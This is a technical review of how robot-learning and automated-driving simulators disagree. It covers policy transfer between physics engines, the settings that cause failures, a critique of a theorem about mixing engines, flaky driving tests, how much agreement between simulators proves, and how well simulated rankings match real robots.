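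Artifacts were rare and slow on the two MuJoCo benchmarks, with two in 400 LIBERO episodes and five in 300 RoboCasa episodes, none faster than 1.6 m/s. The tasks and policies differ from RoboTwin's, so the engine may not fully explain the difference in artifacts. MuJoCo can also report false contacts. In one of the LIBERO episodes, it reported a mug 243 mm inside a plate of the microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm.

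In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, objects also sit partly inside the floor or a table, by up to 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s when the simulation starts. Even so, π0.5 succeeded in 96.2 percent of the episodes that began from these states and 94.8 percent of the others. LIBERO lets the scene settle for 15 control steps before the policy acts, and by then the objects have come to rest.

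## Running the same robot controller in several simulators

Zhou and colleagues changed only one engine setting. A broader test is to run the same policy in a different simulator. Roboticists call this sim-to-sim transfer when the policy was trained in another simulator. They do it mostly with legged robots, whose policies usually take joint angles and body motion as input rather than camera images, so the second simulator doesn't have to match the first one's rendering.

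Many teams use the test as an easy check before they risk a real robot. If the policy fails in the second simulator, they can't tell from the score whether the physics differs or the policy was connected to the simulator incorrectly.

### What the robot file leaves open

Two simulators can load the same robot file, with the same links, joints, masses and collision shapes, and still simulate different robots.

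One difference between simulators is the drive mode, which determines how a policy's output becomes a motor torque. In position mode, the engine receives a target angle and computes the torque as part of each simulation step. In effort mode, code outside the engine computes the torque, and the engine holds it constant until the next command. The same controller gains can therefore produce different motion in the two modes.

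Rotor inertia is easier to overlook. A geared motor's rotor spins faster than the joint it drives, and with a gear ratio of $N$ it resists the joint's acceleration as if its inertia were $N^2$ times larger. Simulators have a separate setting for this, often called armature, which Isaac Gym sets to zero by default. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a quadruped in Isaac Gym to walk on its hind legs and found that a rotor inertia of zero made it fail in MuJoCo.

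A likely reason is numerical. Suppose a controller brakes a joint with damping $k_d$, and the engine holds that torque for a time step $\Delta t$. With a joint inertia $I$, the joint's speed changes from $v$ to

$$v^{+} = \left(1 - \frac{k_d\,\Delta t}{I}\right)v$$

If the fraction is larger than 2, every step reverses the joint's direction and increases its speed. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) fitted the damping and rotor inertia for MiNI-Q, a four-legged robot that weighs 270 g. With those values and a 2 ms step, the fraction is about 0.08. Without the rotor's inertia, it would be about 22, even if all of the lower leg's 1 g mass were 5 cm from the knee.

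D'Elia and colleagues then gave the joints a rotor inertia of 0.005 kg m² in five test conditions and 0.002 kg m² in a sixth. The robot stayed up in MuJoCo in all six. The mean squared error in its turning speed there was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large as in Isaac Gym, while the error in its linear speed was slightly smaller. These ratios are rough, because two of the six conditions appear to describe the same settings, yet their turning errors in Isaac Gym were 0.17 and 0.23.

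Self-collision is a third difference. Some developers switch off contact between the robot's own parts, which saves computation but lets one leg pass through the other. A policy trained this way can learn movements that are impossible when the parts do collide.

The policy also receives its observations as an unlabeled list of numbers. If the second simulator lists the joints in another order, or gives angles in degrees instead of radians, the robot will probably fall even if the physics is identical. Timing errors are harder to spot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that the released evaluation code for one simulator supplied each joint command one step later than the training code did.

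### Separating interface errors from physics differences

Flores Alvarez and colleagues checked MiNI-Q's motor model, observation code and physics separately, which made it easier to trace a failure to its source. They started with the motors, mounting a single leg with its foot in the air so that contact could not affect its motion. They then moved each joint through a set of test commands and fitted the motor model in MuJoCo to the recorded motion, which reduced the typical error from about 0.49 radians to less than 0.03.

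In another check, they fed the same recorded robot states through each simulator's observation code. The outputs agreed to the limit of single-precision arithmetic. This test runs no physics, so any mismatch would have come from an interface error in the ordering, scaling or angle conventions.

To compare the physics, Flores Alvarez and colleagues replayed a recorded run in MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab with the same policy and motor parameters. In Isaac Gym's effort mode, the robot with its 1 g lower legs failed outright. They attribute the failure to Isaac Gym holding each torque over a 2 ms step while its contact solver iterated. MuJoCo used a 1 ms step. They found the problem before putting the policy on the physical robot and switched training to position mode, which is also the only mode the robot's firmware interface accepts.

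Their explanation is plausible, but the two simulators differed in both step length and contact solver. A run in Isaac Gym's effort mode with a 1 ms step would have helped to separate the effect of step length from that of the solver.

These checks could not catch every cause of failure. On the real robot, the policy recovered from 24 of 30 drops and throws. The six failures included motors that shut off from overcurrent, a dislodged battery contact and a slipped belt tooth. Simulators that all leave out such faults will not predict these failures, even when their results agree.

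A stricter test of the physics starts each engine from the same state, applies the same command and compares the results after one control step. Lu and Chen (2026) did this in *VMimic* for 16,384 states of the humanoid robot Unitree G1, using a high-precision run of MuJoCo as the reference. After 20 ms, the median error in velocity was about one part in a million for both MuJoCo Warp and their own engine, NablaEngine, but 5.5 percent for Genesis. The test involves no policy or observation code, so a difference that large must come from the physics or the robot model.

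### Humanoid policies trained in three simulators

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same model of humanoid to imitate 14 human motions, using Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis separately and together. In combined training, one learning program collects experience from several simulators at once. A translation layer sets friction, motor gains and time steps as consistently as each simulator allows, and converts units, reference frames and action ranges.

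They also ran the policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. An attempt failed if the robot's body parts were ever, on average, more than 0.5 m from their intended positions. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
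| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Training in all three simulators gave 56.4 percent in MuJoCo, 92.9 percent in Isaac Gym and 100 percent in Isaac Sim.

In the first three rows, the four test simulators ranked the policies in four different orders, so a ranking from one simulator may not hold in another. Each policy came first in the simulator it was trained in, and none was trained in MuJoCo. This is a harsher test than a benchmark in which all the policies were trained in the same simulator, but it shows how large an advantage a policy can have in its training simulator.

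Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet the Isaac Gym policy succeeded in only 32.1 percent of attempts in Isaac Sim, and the Isaac Sim policy in 14.3 percent in Isaac Gym. Different contact laws therefore can't fully explain the low success rates. The engine version, its settings, the motor model or a remaining interface error could each be responsible. Separate checks like those for MiNI-Q would help distinguish these causes.

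Lei and colleagues report that combined training improves success in MuJoCo by 52.8 percent. This is a difference in percentage points, from 3.6 percent for the weakest of the three single-simulator policies to 56.4 percent with combined training. The gain over the Isaac Gym policy is 6.4 points. All the success rates are multiples of 1/140, which suggests ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If so, the gain over the Isaac Gym policy is nine attempts out of 140.

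Training in more simulators did not always help. Adding Isaac Sim to training in Genesis lowered success in MuJoCo from 12.1 to 10.0 percent, so much of the three-simulator result may come from including Isaac Gym. The best evidence that the simulators complement each other comes from the tests in Isaac Gym. The policy trained only in Genesis succeeded there in 4.3 percent of attempts and the one trained only in Isaac Sim in 14.3 percent, while the policy trained in both succeeded in 40 percent.

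Combined training adds little time, with an iteration taking 5.0 seconds for all three simulators and 4.7 for Genesis alone. Training in one simulator after another was less effective, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned in the earlier ones.

### The theorem behind mixing engines

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that mixing engines narrows the sim-to-real gap. Let $T_0(s,a)$ be the real distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T_i(s,a)$ be the distribution in engine $i$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one into the other. The worst error of engine $i$ is then

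$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a}\, W_1\big(T_0(s,a),\,T_i(s,a)\big)$$

They define the gap $G_i$ as the largest difference, over a set of policies, between the total reward a policy earns in the engine and in reality. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If a small change in the state can change the expected future reward by at most $L_V$ times its size, an error of $\Delta_i$ at every step adds up to at most

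$$G_i \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_V\,\Delta_i$$

The mixture of engines is $T_Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It has its own worst error $\Delta_Q$ and gap $G_Q$, and the same bound applies. According to the theorem, $G_Q \le \min_i G_i$, so the mixture is at least as good as the best single engine by this measure.

The theorem is false as stated. If one engine is exact, its gap is zero, and giving any weight to an inaccurate engine will generally make the gap larger. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the mixture is closer to reality than every single engine, but the theorem doesn't include that condition. A mixture can always at least match the best engine, because it can give that engine all the weight. But to find the right weights, a developer would have to know how far each engine is from reality.

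The proof has another flaw even when the assumption holds. It shows that the mixture has a lower upper bound on the gap, which doesn't guarantee that the gap itself is smaller. Lei and colleagues infer a smaller gap by asserting that the bound is tight for the best single engine, but this isn't true in general.

The assumption is also harder to satisfy than their diagram suggests. They draw reality as a point among the engines, so that a blend of engines is closer to it. Suppose a box really slides 10 cm, while engine A moves it 8 cm and engine B moves it 12 cm. An equal mixture moves the box 8 cm half the time and 12 cm the other half, never 10 cm, so its average error is still 2 cm. When the real outcome is a single definite state, the mixture's error is the weighted average of the engines' errors, so it can't be smaller than the better engine's error in that situation.

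A mixture can still reduce the worst error if the engines go wrong in different situations, as in this invented example:

| Situation | Error of engine A | Error of engine B | Error of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot sticks | 0 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm |
| Foot slides | 4 mm | 0 mm | 2 mm |
| Worst case | 4 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm |

The theorem doesn't quite describe PolySim's training either, because the mixture $T_Q$ picks an engine at every step, while PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one engine.

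A simpler argument for mixing engines is that a policy has to work in all of them, so it can't depend on a quirk of one. The MuJoCo results give this some support. The real-robot test adds little. Lei and colleagues report that their combined policies worked on a physical G1, but they don't compare them with a policy trained in one engine, and the combined policies had also trained with randomized parameters.

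### Yaw oscillation in one simulator and sliding feet in another

In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained in Isaac Gym and ran it in both Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot was a Unitree B1 quadruped with an arm on its back. It followed a 23-second sequence of walking and turning commands with the arm held low, at mid-height or high. The table shows the average errors in forward speed (metres per second) and turning speed (radians per second).

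| Error and arm position | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo, default friction setting | MuJoCo, stiffer friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, arm low | 0.144 | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Forward speed, arm in the middle | 0.144 | 0.123 | 0.109 |
| Forward speed, arm high | 0.163 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Turning speed, arm low | 0.231 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Turning speed, arm in the middle | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| Turning speed, arm high | 0.114 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

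In Isaac Gym with the arm low, the body kept twisting from side to side, even when the robot was commanded to stand still. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PhysX's abrupt contact impulses acting on unevenly loaded feet. In MuJoCo the body was steadier, but the feet slid while the robot stood, as one would expect from MuJoCo's soft friction. The MuJoCo setup also had its own rebuilt robot model and control loop, so the contact laws may not explain all of the difference.

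Liu and colleagues then raised a MuJoCo setting called impratio from 1 to 100, which makes friction stiffer without changing the friction coefficient. The sliding almost disappeared, and the error while standing fell to 0.00 in all three arm positions. They call this error artificially low, because the policy was the same and only the grip had changed. They are right that the policy shouldn't get credit for the better score, but the stiffer setting is not clearly unrealistic, since the sliding at the default setting is itself an error. Over the whole sequence, the change moved the average errors by no more than 0.014.

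Liu and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusion that the low arm position gives the largest errors and the high one the smallest in every simulator. In Isaac Gym the forward error was largest with the arm high, and in MuJoCo with default friction it was smallest with the arm low. On the physical robot, the middle position worked best, the high position made the body shake, and the low position slowed the robot without persistent oscillation. The most visible instability in Isaac Gym had therefore occurred at a different arm position than on the physical robot, and MuJoCo had shown none.

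### Transfer without measurable loss

Lu and Chen report much better transfer. They trained a policy for the G1 to follow 40 motion-capture clips totaling 2.45 hours. The score is the share of the maximum reward that the robot earns, averaged over the clips. A robot that falls earns nothing for the rest of the clip. They ran the same policies in NablaEngine and MuJoCo Warp.

| Policy | Trained in | Score in NablaEngine | Score in MuJoCo Warp |
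|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, 6,000 updates | NablaEngine | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Earlier version, 6,000 updates | MuJoCo Warp | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Final version, 24,000 updates | NablaEngine | 0.930 | 0.930 |

The half-trained policies scored about 0.01 higher in the engine they were trained in than in the other engine, which is within the noise for clips where the robot falls. The final policies' scores in the two engines differed by at most 0.001 in each of five training runs.

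Both engines in this test implement MuJoCo's contact model, so the result does not contradict the PolySim results. The test shows that two separate implementations of the same physics can give the same score, even though contact can amplify tiny numerical differences. It doesn't show what would happen in PhysX.

In a second set of tests, Lu and Chen checked which settings mattered, using policies from InstantTrack, a rival method whose developer trained without self-collision. Using 10 or 100 solver iterations made no measurable difference, and changing the collision shapes changed the score by about 0.02. Turning on self-collision lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.75. That drop is about three times the lead of Lu and Chen's method over InstantTrack when both trained with self-collision on (0.929 to 0.890).

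Self-collision makes the task barely harder. InstantTrack reached 0.890 when it trained with self-collision on, and 0.900 when it trained and ran with it off. Most of the loss must therefore come from contacts that were absent in training. MuJoCo's solver here uses Newton's method, which usually needs few iterations, so the result for solver iterations may not carry over to engines such as PhysX, where the iteration count did matter for RoboTwin's can.

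### Robots that avoid falling by standing still

Singh's audit concerns the Robotic World Model, a simulator that uses a neural network instead of a physics engine. The network predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a quadruped, from its recent states and joint commands. Singh trained policies by having them act within the predictions of 33 versions of the network, then tested them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

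Every network that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still. A robot that stands still has a fall rate of zero, so fall rate alone would rank it above a robot that walked well in 95 test episodes and fell in one.

Singh therefore also used a walking score, which gives each time step the value

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|v-c\|^2+(\omega-c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

Here $v$ and $\omega$ are the robot's walking and turning speeds, and $c$ and $c_\omega$ are the commanded ones. A robot that is 0.5 metres per second too slow scores 0.37, and every step after a fall scores zero. Over 96 episodes of 20 seconds, the developers' own policy averaged 0.942 and standing still averaged 0.069.

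Tracking error can mislead in a similar way. In the PolySim tests in MuJoCo, the Isaac Gym policy succeeded about fourteen times as often as the Isaac Sim policy but had a larger average position error, 214 mm compared with 175 mm. This is probably because an attempt that fails early has less time to drift.

Better predictions did not produce better policies in Singh's tests either. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released network on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 then predicted that model's motion more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause such a failure. Singh had also planned to test whether any check on a network could predict how its policies would rank, but the results were inconclusive. In a secondary test, running the developers'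 walking policy inside each network ranked the networks well.

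## Cross-simulator testing of automated driving

Most comparisons of robot policies across simulators report averages, such as a policy's success rate in each one. A safety assessor also needs to know whether a particular scenario that ends in failure in one simulator would do so in another. The most direct evidence comes from automated driving. Staging near-collisions on real roads is dangerous and expensive, so engineers search for them in simulation. They can often describe a driving scenario with a few numbers, such as speeds and starting positions. This lets them rebuild it in a second simulator and compare outcomes scenario by scenario.

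Driving simulators disagree for different reasons than robot simulators do. Until a crash, the main contact is between tyres and road, so differences in cameras, sensors, steering and timing matter more than differences in contact solvers. The percentages below therefore don't apply to robot manipulation, but the reasoning about agreement between simulators does.

### A pedestrian-warning system in two simulators

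*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) tested an industrial system called PeVi in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver about pedestrians in an area ahead of the car but doesn't brake. In every scenario, the car drove along a straight road and a pedestrian crossed from the right. The scenarios varied in the car's speed and in the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates.

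Borg and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for dangerous scenarios. It repeatedly altered and recombined the most dangerous ones found so far to minimize the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's distance from the warning area, and the time to collision. They ran the search 40 times in each simulator and kept ten scenarios from each run. All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian.

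There were 229 violations among the 400 PreScan scenarios and 236 among the 400 from Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Outcome in the original simulator | Scenarios | Violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| No violation in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Violation in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| No violation in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

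A violation in PreScan was therefore weak evidence of one in Pro-SiVIC, since 22 percent of the scenarios without a violation in PreScan also produced one in Pro-SiVIC. In the other direction, the outcome in Pro-SiVIC predicted the outcome in PreScan very well. This asymmetry doesn't show which simulator is more realistic, because the study included no real car.

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Differences in motion explain about 70 percent of the lost violations. The sensor models may explain some of the rest.

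An engineer would also have looked for different faults depending on the simulator. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations occurred when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed best separated violations from other scenarios. The only consistent pattern across the scenarios from both searches was that PeVi failed whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

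Some of the disagreement may come from how Borg and colleagues connected PeVi to the simulators. PeVi missed about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC because its own simulation ran too slowly. To limit the effect, the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common values. The pedestrians' appearance and arm movements also differed between the simulators, which could affect a camera-based detector.

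### Using two simulators to predict failures in a third

If individual simulators are unreliable, combining them might help. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on lane keeping, in which a neural network steers a car from camera images. They used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as "digital siblings" to predict failures in a third, which models the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car. Because the third platform is also a simulator, the results don't show how well the pair would predict failures of a real car.

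They searched for difficult roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They grouped the roads by sharpest curvature and number of turns, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group. The two simulators' combined prediction for a group was the product of their failure rates, so it was high only if the car often failed in both.

This rule removed some false alarms. On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the third simulator, Donkey. But agreement could also overstate the risk. On one group of roads with a single turn, the car always failed in both Udacity and BeamNG but only half the time in Donkey.

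The study covered three networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had altered to look like photographs. The table gives the correlation between predicted failure rates and those in the Donkey simulator.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | Plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
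| Epoch | Plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2 | Altered | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Altered | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Altered | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The pair did better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, although for Chauffeur with altered images the difference was only 0.005. The pair's correlation averaged 0.55 over all six cases, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. Biagiola and colleagues also scored how well each method identified the groups that contained failures, and the pair's average lead over BeamNG was again about 0.01. When they used the car's distance from the centre of the lane as the predictor, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the pair in every case. Using two simulators here mainly protected against having picked the worse one.

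### Searching for failures that simulators share

The digital siblings method compares simulators only after each search has finished, so a search can spend hours on failures that occur in just one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduces MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far from its lane in both simulators and by a similar distance.

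They tested three lane-keeping networks in the same three simulators. They called a failure valid if it recurred in all five reruns in every simulator left out of the search. On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for digital siblings and 47 percent for searches in a single simulator.

The last comparison favored pairs, because a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators, while a failure from a pair had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. Pairs would likely have a higher percentage even if searching in two simulators at once had no advantage. For one of the networks, DAVE-2, the best single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as the best pair.

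The results also varied greatly between pairs of simulators. For DAVE-2, 99 percent of the failures shared by BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity, but only 55 percent of those shared by BeamNG and Udacity recurred in Donkey. For another network, TCP, the figures were about 26 and 80 percent.

Sorokin and colleagues found that the car couldn't steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other two simulators. They suggest that this caused many failures specific to Udacity and made it seem especially reliable for confirming failures found elsewhere. If so, the 99 percent is weaker evidence of Udacity's reliability than it seems, because a simulator in which the car leaves its lane easily will confirm almost any failure. The low figure for TCP shows that poor steering can't be the whole explanation.

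They also trained a classifier to predict which roads would produce different outcomes in the two simulators. Most of the roads it picked lay between those where the car clearly failed and those where it clearly stayed in its lane. In these borderline scenarios, a small difference in steering or timing is enough to change the outcome.

### Mixing cheap and detailed simulators

Running every scenario in two detailed simulators is slow. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined a detailed simulator with a simpler one that gives the driving software the exact positions of nearby objects and simplifies vehicle motion. Tests ran 1.8 to 4 times faster in the simpler simulator than in the detailed one. The paper used this combination to test two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX.

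First they ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The outcomes matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all the matches were passes, and only 1.7 percent of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. In most disagreements, the driving software failed in the detailed simulator but passed in the less detailed one.

Two simulators can therefore have a high overall agreement rate without agreeing on any failure. If each produces failures in 10 percent of scenarios, but never in the same ones, they still agree on the other 80 percent.

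SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. The search uses the simple simulator when the classifier predicts agreement and the detailed one otherwise. On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search of the same length in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer runs of the detailed simulator. These counts include only failures that occurred in the detailed simulator. The simple simulator was a poor substitute on its own. In a scenario where another car cuts in, 3,675 tests in the simple simulator found no failure that also occurred in the detailed one.

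The classifier accounts for only part of SimFusion's gain. Sorokin and colleagues tested a version that chose between the simulators at random, and SimFusion's advantage over it was only 17 percent for Autoware Mini and 22 percent for FrenetiX. By these figures, random mixing would account for roughly 70 percent of the gain over the detailed simulator alone.

They also reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, this time using the detailed one. In the pedestrian-braking test, 20 percent of the sampled scenarios failed on the rerun, as did 16 percent in the FrenetiX highway test. SimFusion is a good way to find more failures, but its passes are too unreliable for estimating how often the driving system fails.

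### Tests that change outcome between identical runs

A scenario can also end differently in two runs of the same simulator. Software engineers call a test flaky if its outcome changes when neither the test nor the software under test has changed.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used detailed simulator. They controlled the randomness of the driving system and counted rule violations such as collisions and missed red lights. The counts differed between runs in 31.3 percent of the scenarios. In different runs at one four-way stop, the car passed safely, got stuck facing another car, hit that car, or got stuck and then caused several collisions.

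A second study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer version of CARLA and 220 short routes, and found that 43.6 percent of scenarios were flaky. Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The MetaDrive tests used a different driving system and simpler traffic without pedestrians, so the simulator may not explain the entire difference.

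Flakiness rates vary widely between simulation set-ups. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined five set-ups. Up to 74 percent of the tests in some of these set-ups showed "hard" flakiness, meaning that a test passed in some runs and failed in others, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) found flakiness in only 1 to 5 percent of its tests and discarded them. Discarding flaky tests gives cleaner data, but it may also remove the borderline scenarios in which a real car would sometimes fail.

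One cause is the game engine on which many driving simulators run. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance et al., 2021) showed that repeated runs in CARLA, which uses the Unreal Engine, put cars and pedestrians in different positions. Game engines divide their work among processor threads to save time, and the threads don't always finish in the same order. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Messages between the simulator and the driving software can also arrive at slightly different times. These small differences can change which car goes first at a junction.

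Other randomness is intentional, such as when simulated drivers choose actions at random. Developers can make it repeatable by fixing the random seed. The same applies to robot policies that sample their actions. Valle and colleagues name this sampling as the main source of variation when the robot policy GR00T N1.7 runs in LIBERO.

Flakiness also biases a search for failures. The search keeps the worst results, including ordinary scenarios that happened to go badly once, so some failures will disappear when someone reruns the scenarios, even in the same simulator.

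Any comparison between simulators has to allow for this. Suppose a scenario fails with probability $p_A$ in simulator A and $p_B$ in simulator B. Two independent runs in A have different outcomes with probability $D_{AA} = 2p_A(1-p_A)$, and likewise for B. For one run in each simulator, the probability of different outcomes is

$$D_{AB} = p_A(1-p_B)+p_B(1-p_A) = \frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2} + (p_A-p_B)^2$$

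The last term is never negative, so two simulators must disagree with each other at least as often as, on average, repeated runs of the same simulator disagree. If a scenario fails half the time in both simulators, one run from each will give different results half the time, even though the failure rates are equal.

The share of flaky scenarios is larger than this floor, because a scenario counts as flaky if even one run in ten has a different outcome. If each flaky scenario in the first CARLA study had two possible outcomes, two randomly chosen runs would differ in about 6 to 17 percent of all scenarios. The loss of 66 percent of PreScan's violations is far above that range, although PreScan may be more or less repeatable than CARLA. To measure how much two simulators differ beyond run-to-run variation, researchers should run each scenario several times in both and compare the failure rates.

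### How much agreement proves

When a failure recurs in a second simulator, the added confidence that it is real depends on whether the two simulators have the same errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenarios, 200 would end in failure in reality. Each simulator produces a failure in 80 percent of those 200 and in 20 percent of the other 800. That gives 160 correct failures and 160 false ones, so a failure in one simulator is real half the time. If the simulators' errors are independent, both produce a failure in 128 of the 200 real cases (80 percent of 160) and in 32 of the other 800 (20 percent of 160), so a failure in both is 80 percent likely to be real. If they make exactly the same errors, the probability stays at 50 percent.

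Real pairs of simulators probably fall in between. Suppose the second simulator repeats the first one's outcome in a random half of the scenarios and gives an independent outcome in the rest.

| Chance that the scenario is a real failure | Independent errors | Half the outcomes copied | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in both simulators | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Failure in neither | 1.5% | 4% | 5.9% |

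If half the outcomes are copied, a second failure raises the probability only from 50 to 60 percent, whereas it would rise to 80 percent if the errors were independent.

Simulators can share errors when they use the same software or modeling assumptions. Udacity and Donkey both run on the game engine Unity, and two simulators may use the same wrong value for tyre grip or the same idealized camera with a clean lens. Even simulators with unrelated code can share errors because researchers give them the same scenarios and failure checks. All three lane-keeping simulators showed clean asphalt in sunny weather, so agreement among them provides no evidence about rain or worn lane markings.

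Knowing which physics engines two simulators use isn't enough to tell whether they will make the same errors. In the robot tests, Newton and Isaac Sim had nearly the same errors on foam despite using different methods, while humanoid policies often failed when moved between two simulators that both use PhysX.

Agreement that a scenario is safe needs the same scrutiny. In the example, both simulators miss 8 of the 200 real failures if their errors are independent, and 40 if their errors are identical. An assessor who assumes independence when the errors are identical would expect only a fifth of the failures that both simulators miss. Missed failures are also harder to notice, because engineers investigate simulated failures but have little reason to watch a recording of a car that passed in both simulators.

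The right rule for combining simulator results depends on the purpose of the testing. Borg and colleagues recommend basing the analysis mainly on results that recur in several simulators. This reduces false alarms but can discard real failures. If two simulators' errors are independent, requiring a failure in both catches 64 percent of real failures, and 80 percent of the reported failures are real. Accepting a failure in either one catches 96 percent, but only 40 percent of the reported failures are real. In a safety assessment, a failure in just one simulator is worth investigating because missing a real failure may do more harm than a false alarm.

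Researchers can't tell from the agreement rate alone how many errors two simulators share. Two very accurate simulators will agree almost all the time, and so will two copies of the same inaccurate one. To tell these cases apart, researchers need scenarios whose real outcomes they know.

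## Simulated rankings compared with real robots

Most studies that run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot cover only a few policies. The simulators also tend to differ from reality in several ways at once, including camera images, arm control and physics. This makes it hard to tell how much the accuracy of the physics affects whether the simulated ranking matches the real one.

### Navigation agents that slid along walls

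Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran an early test of this kind with a small wheeled robot. They set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, scanned each one, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Each of nine trained agents then made 45 attempts in the simulator and 45 in the room, driving between the same points. The real attempts took about 40 hours.

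The researchers started with roughly the settings of a public Habitat competition from that year. With those settings, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success on the real robot varied widely. The Pearson correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. One cause was that Habitat let agents slide along a wall after driving into it, and they had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop when it hit a wall.

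Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of two settings, sliding on or off and the amount of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation for success to 0.844. For SPL, a score that combines success with the efficiency of the path, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of agents in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. By the published averages, the mean absolute error in SPL also fell, from 0.14 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

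Since the researchers chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine agents in the same room, the new correlations are probably somewhat too high. The best setting for movement error is also odd, because real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. The finding about sliding is more convincing because it has a clear physical explanation. Most navigation researchers now turn sliding off, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). But it remains on by default, and the code for at least one published method, FGPrompt, appears to leave it on.

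### Ranking as the test of a manipulation simulator

In SIMPLER, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to robot arms. They mainly compared six policies on three tasks with a Google robot: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924. The MMRV, which weights each ranking error by the gap in real success rates between the misranked policies, averaged 0.056.

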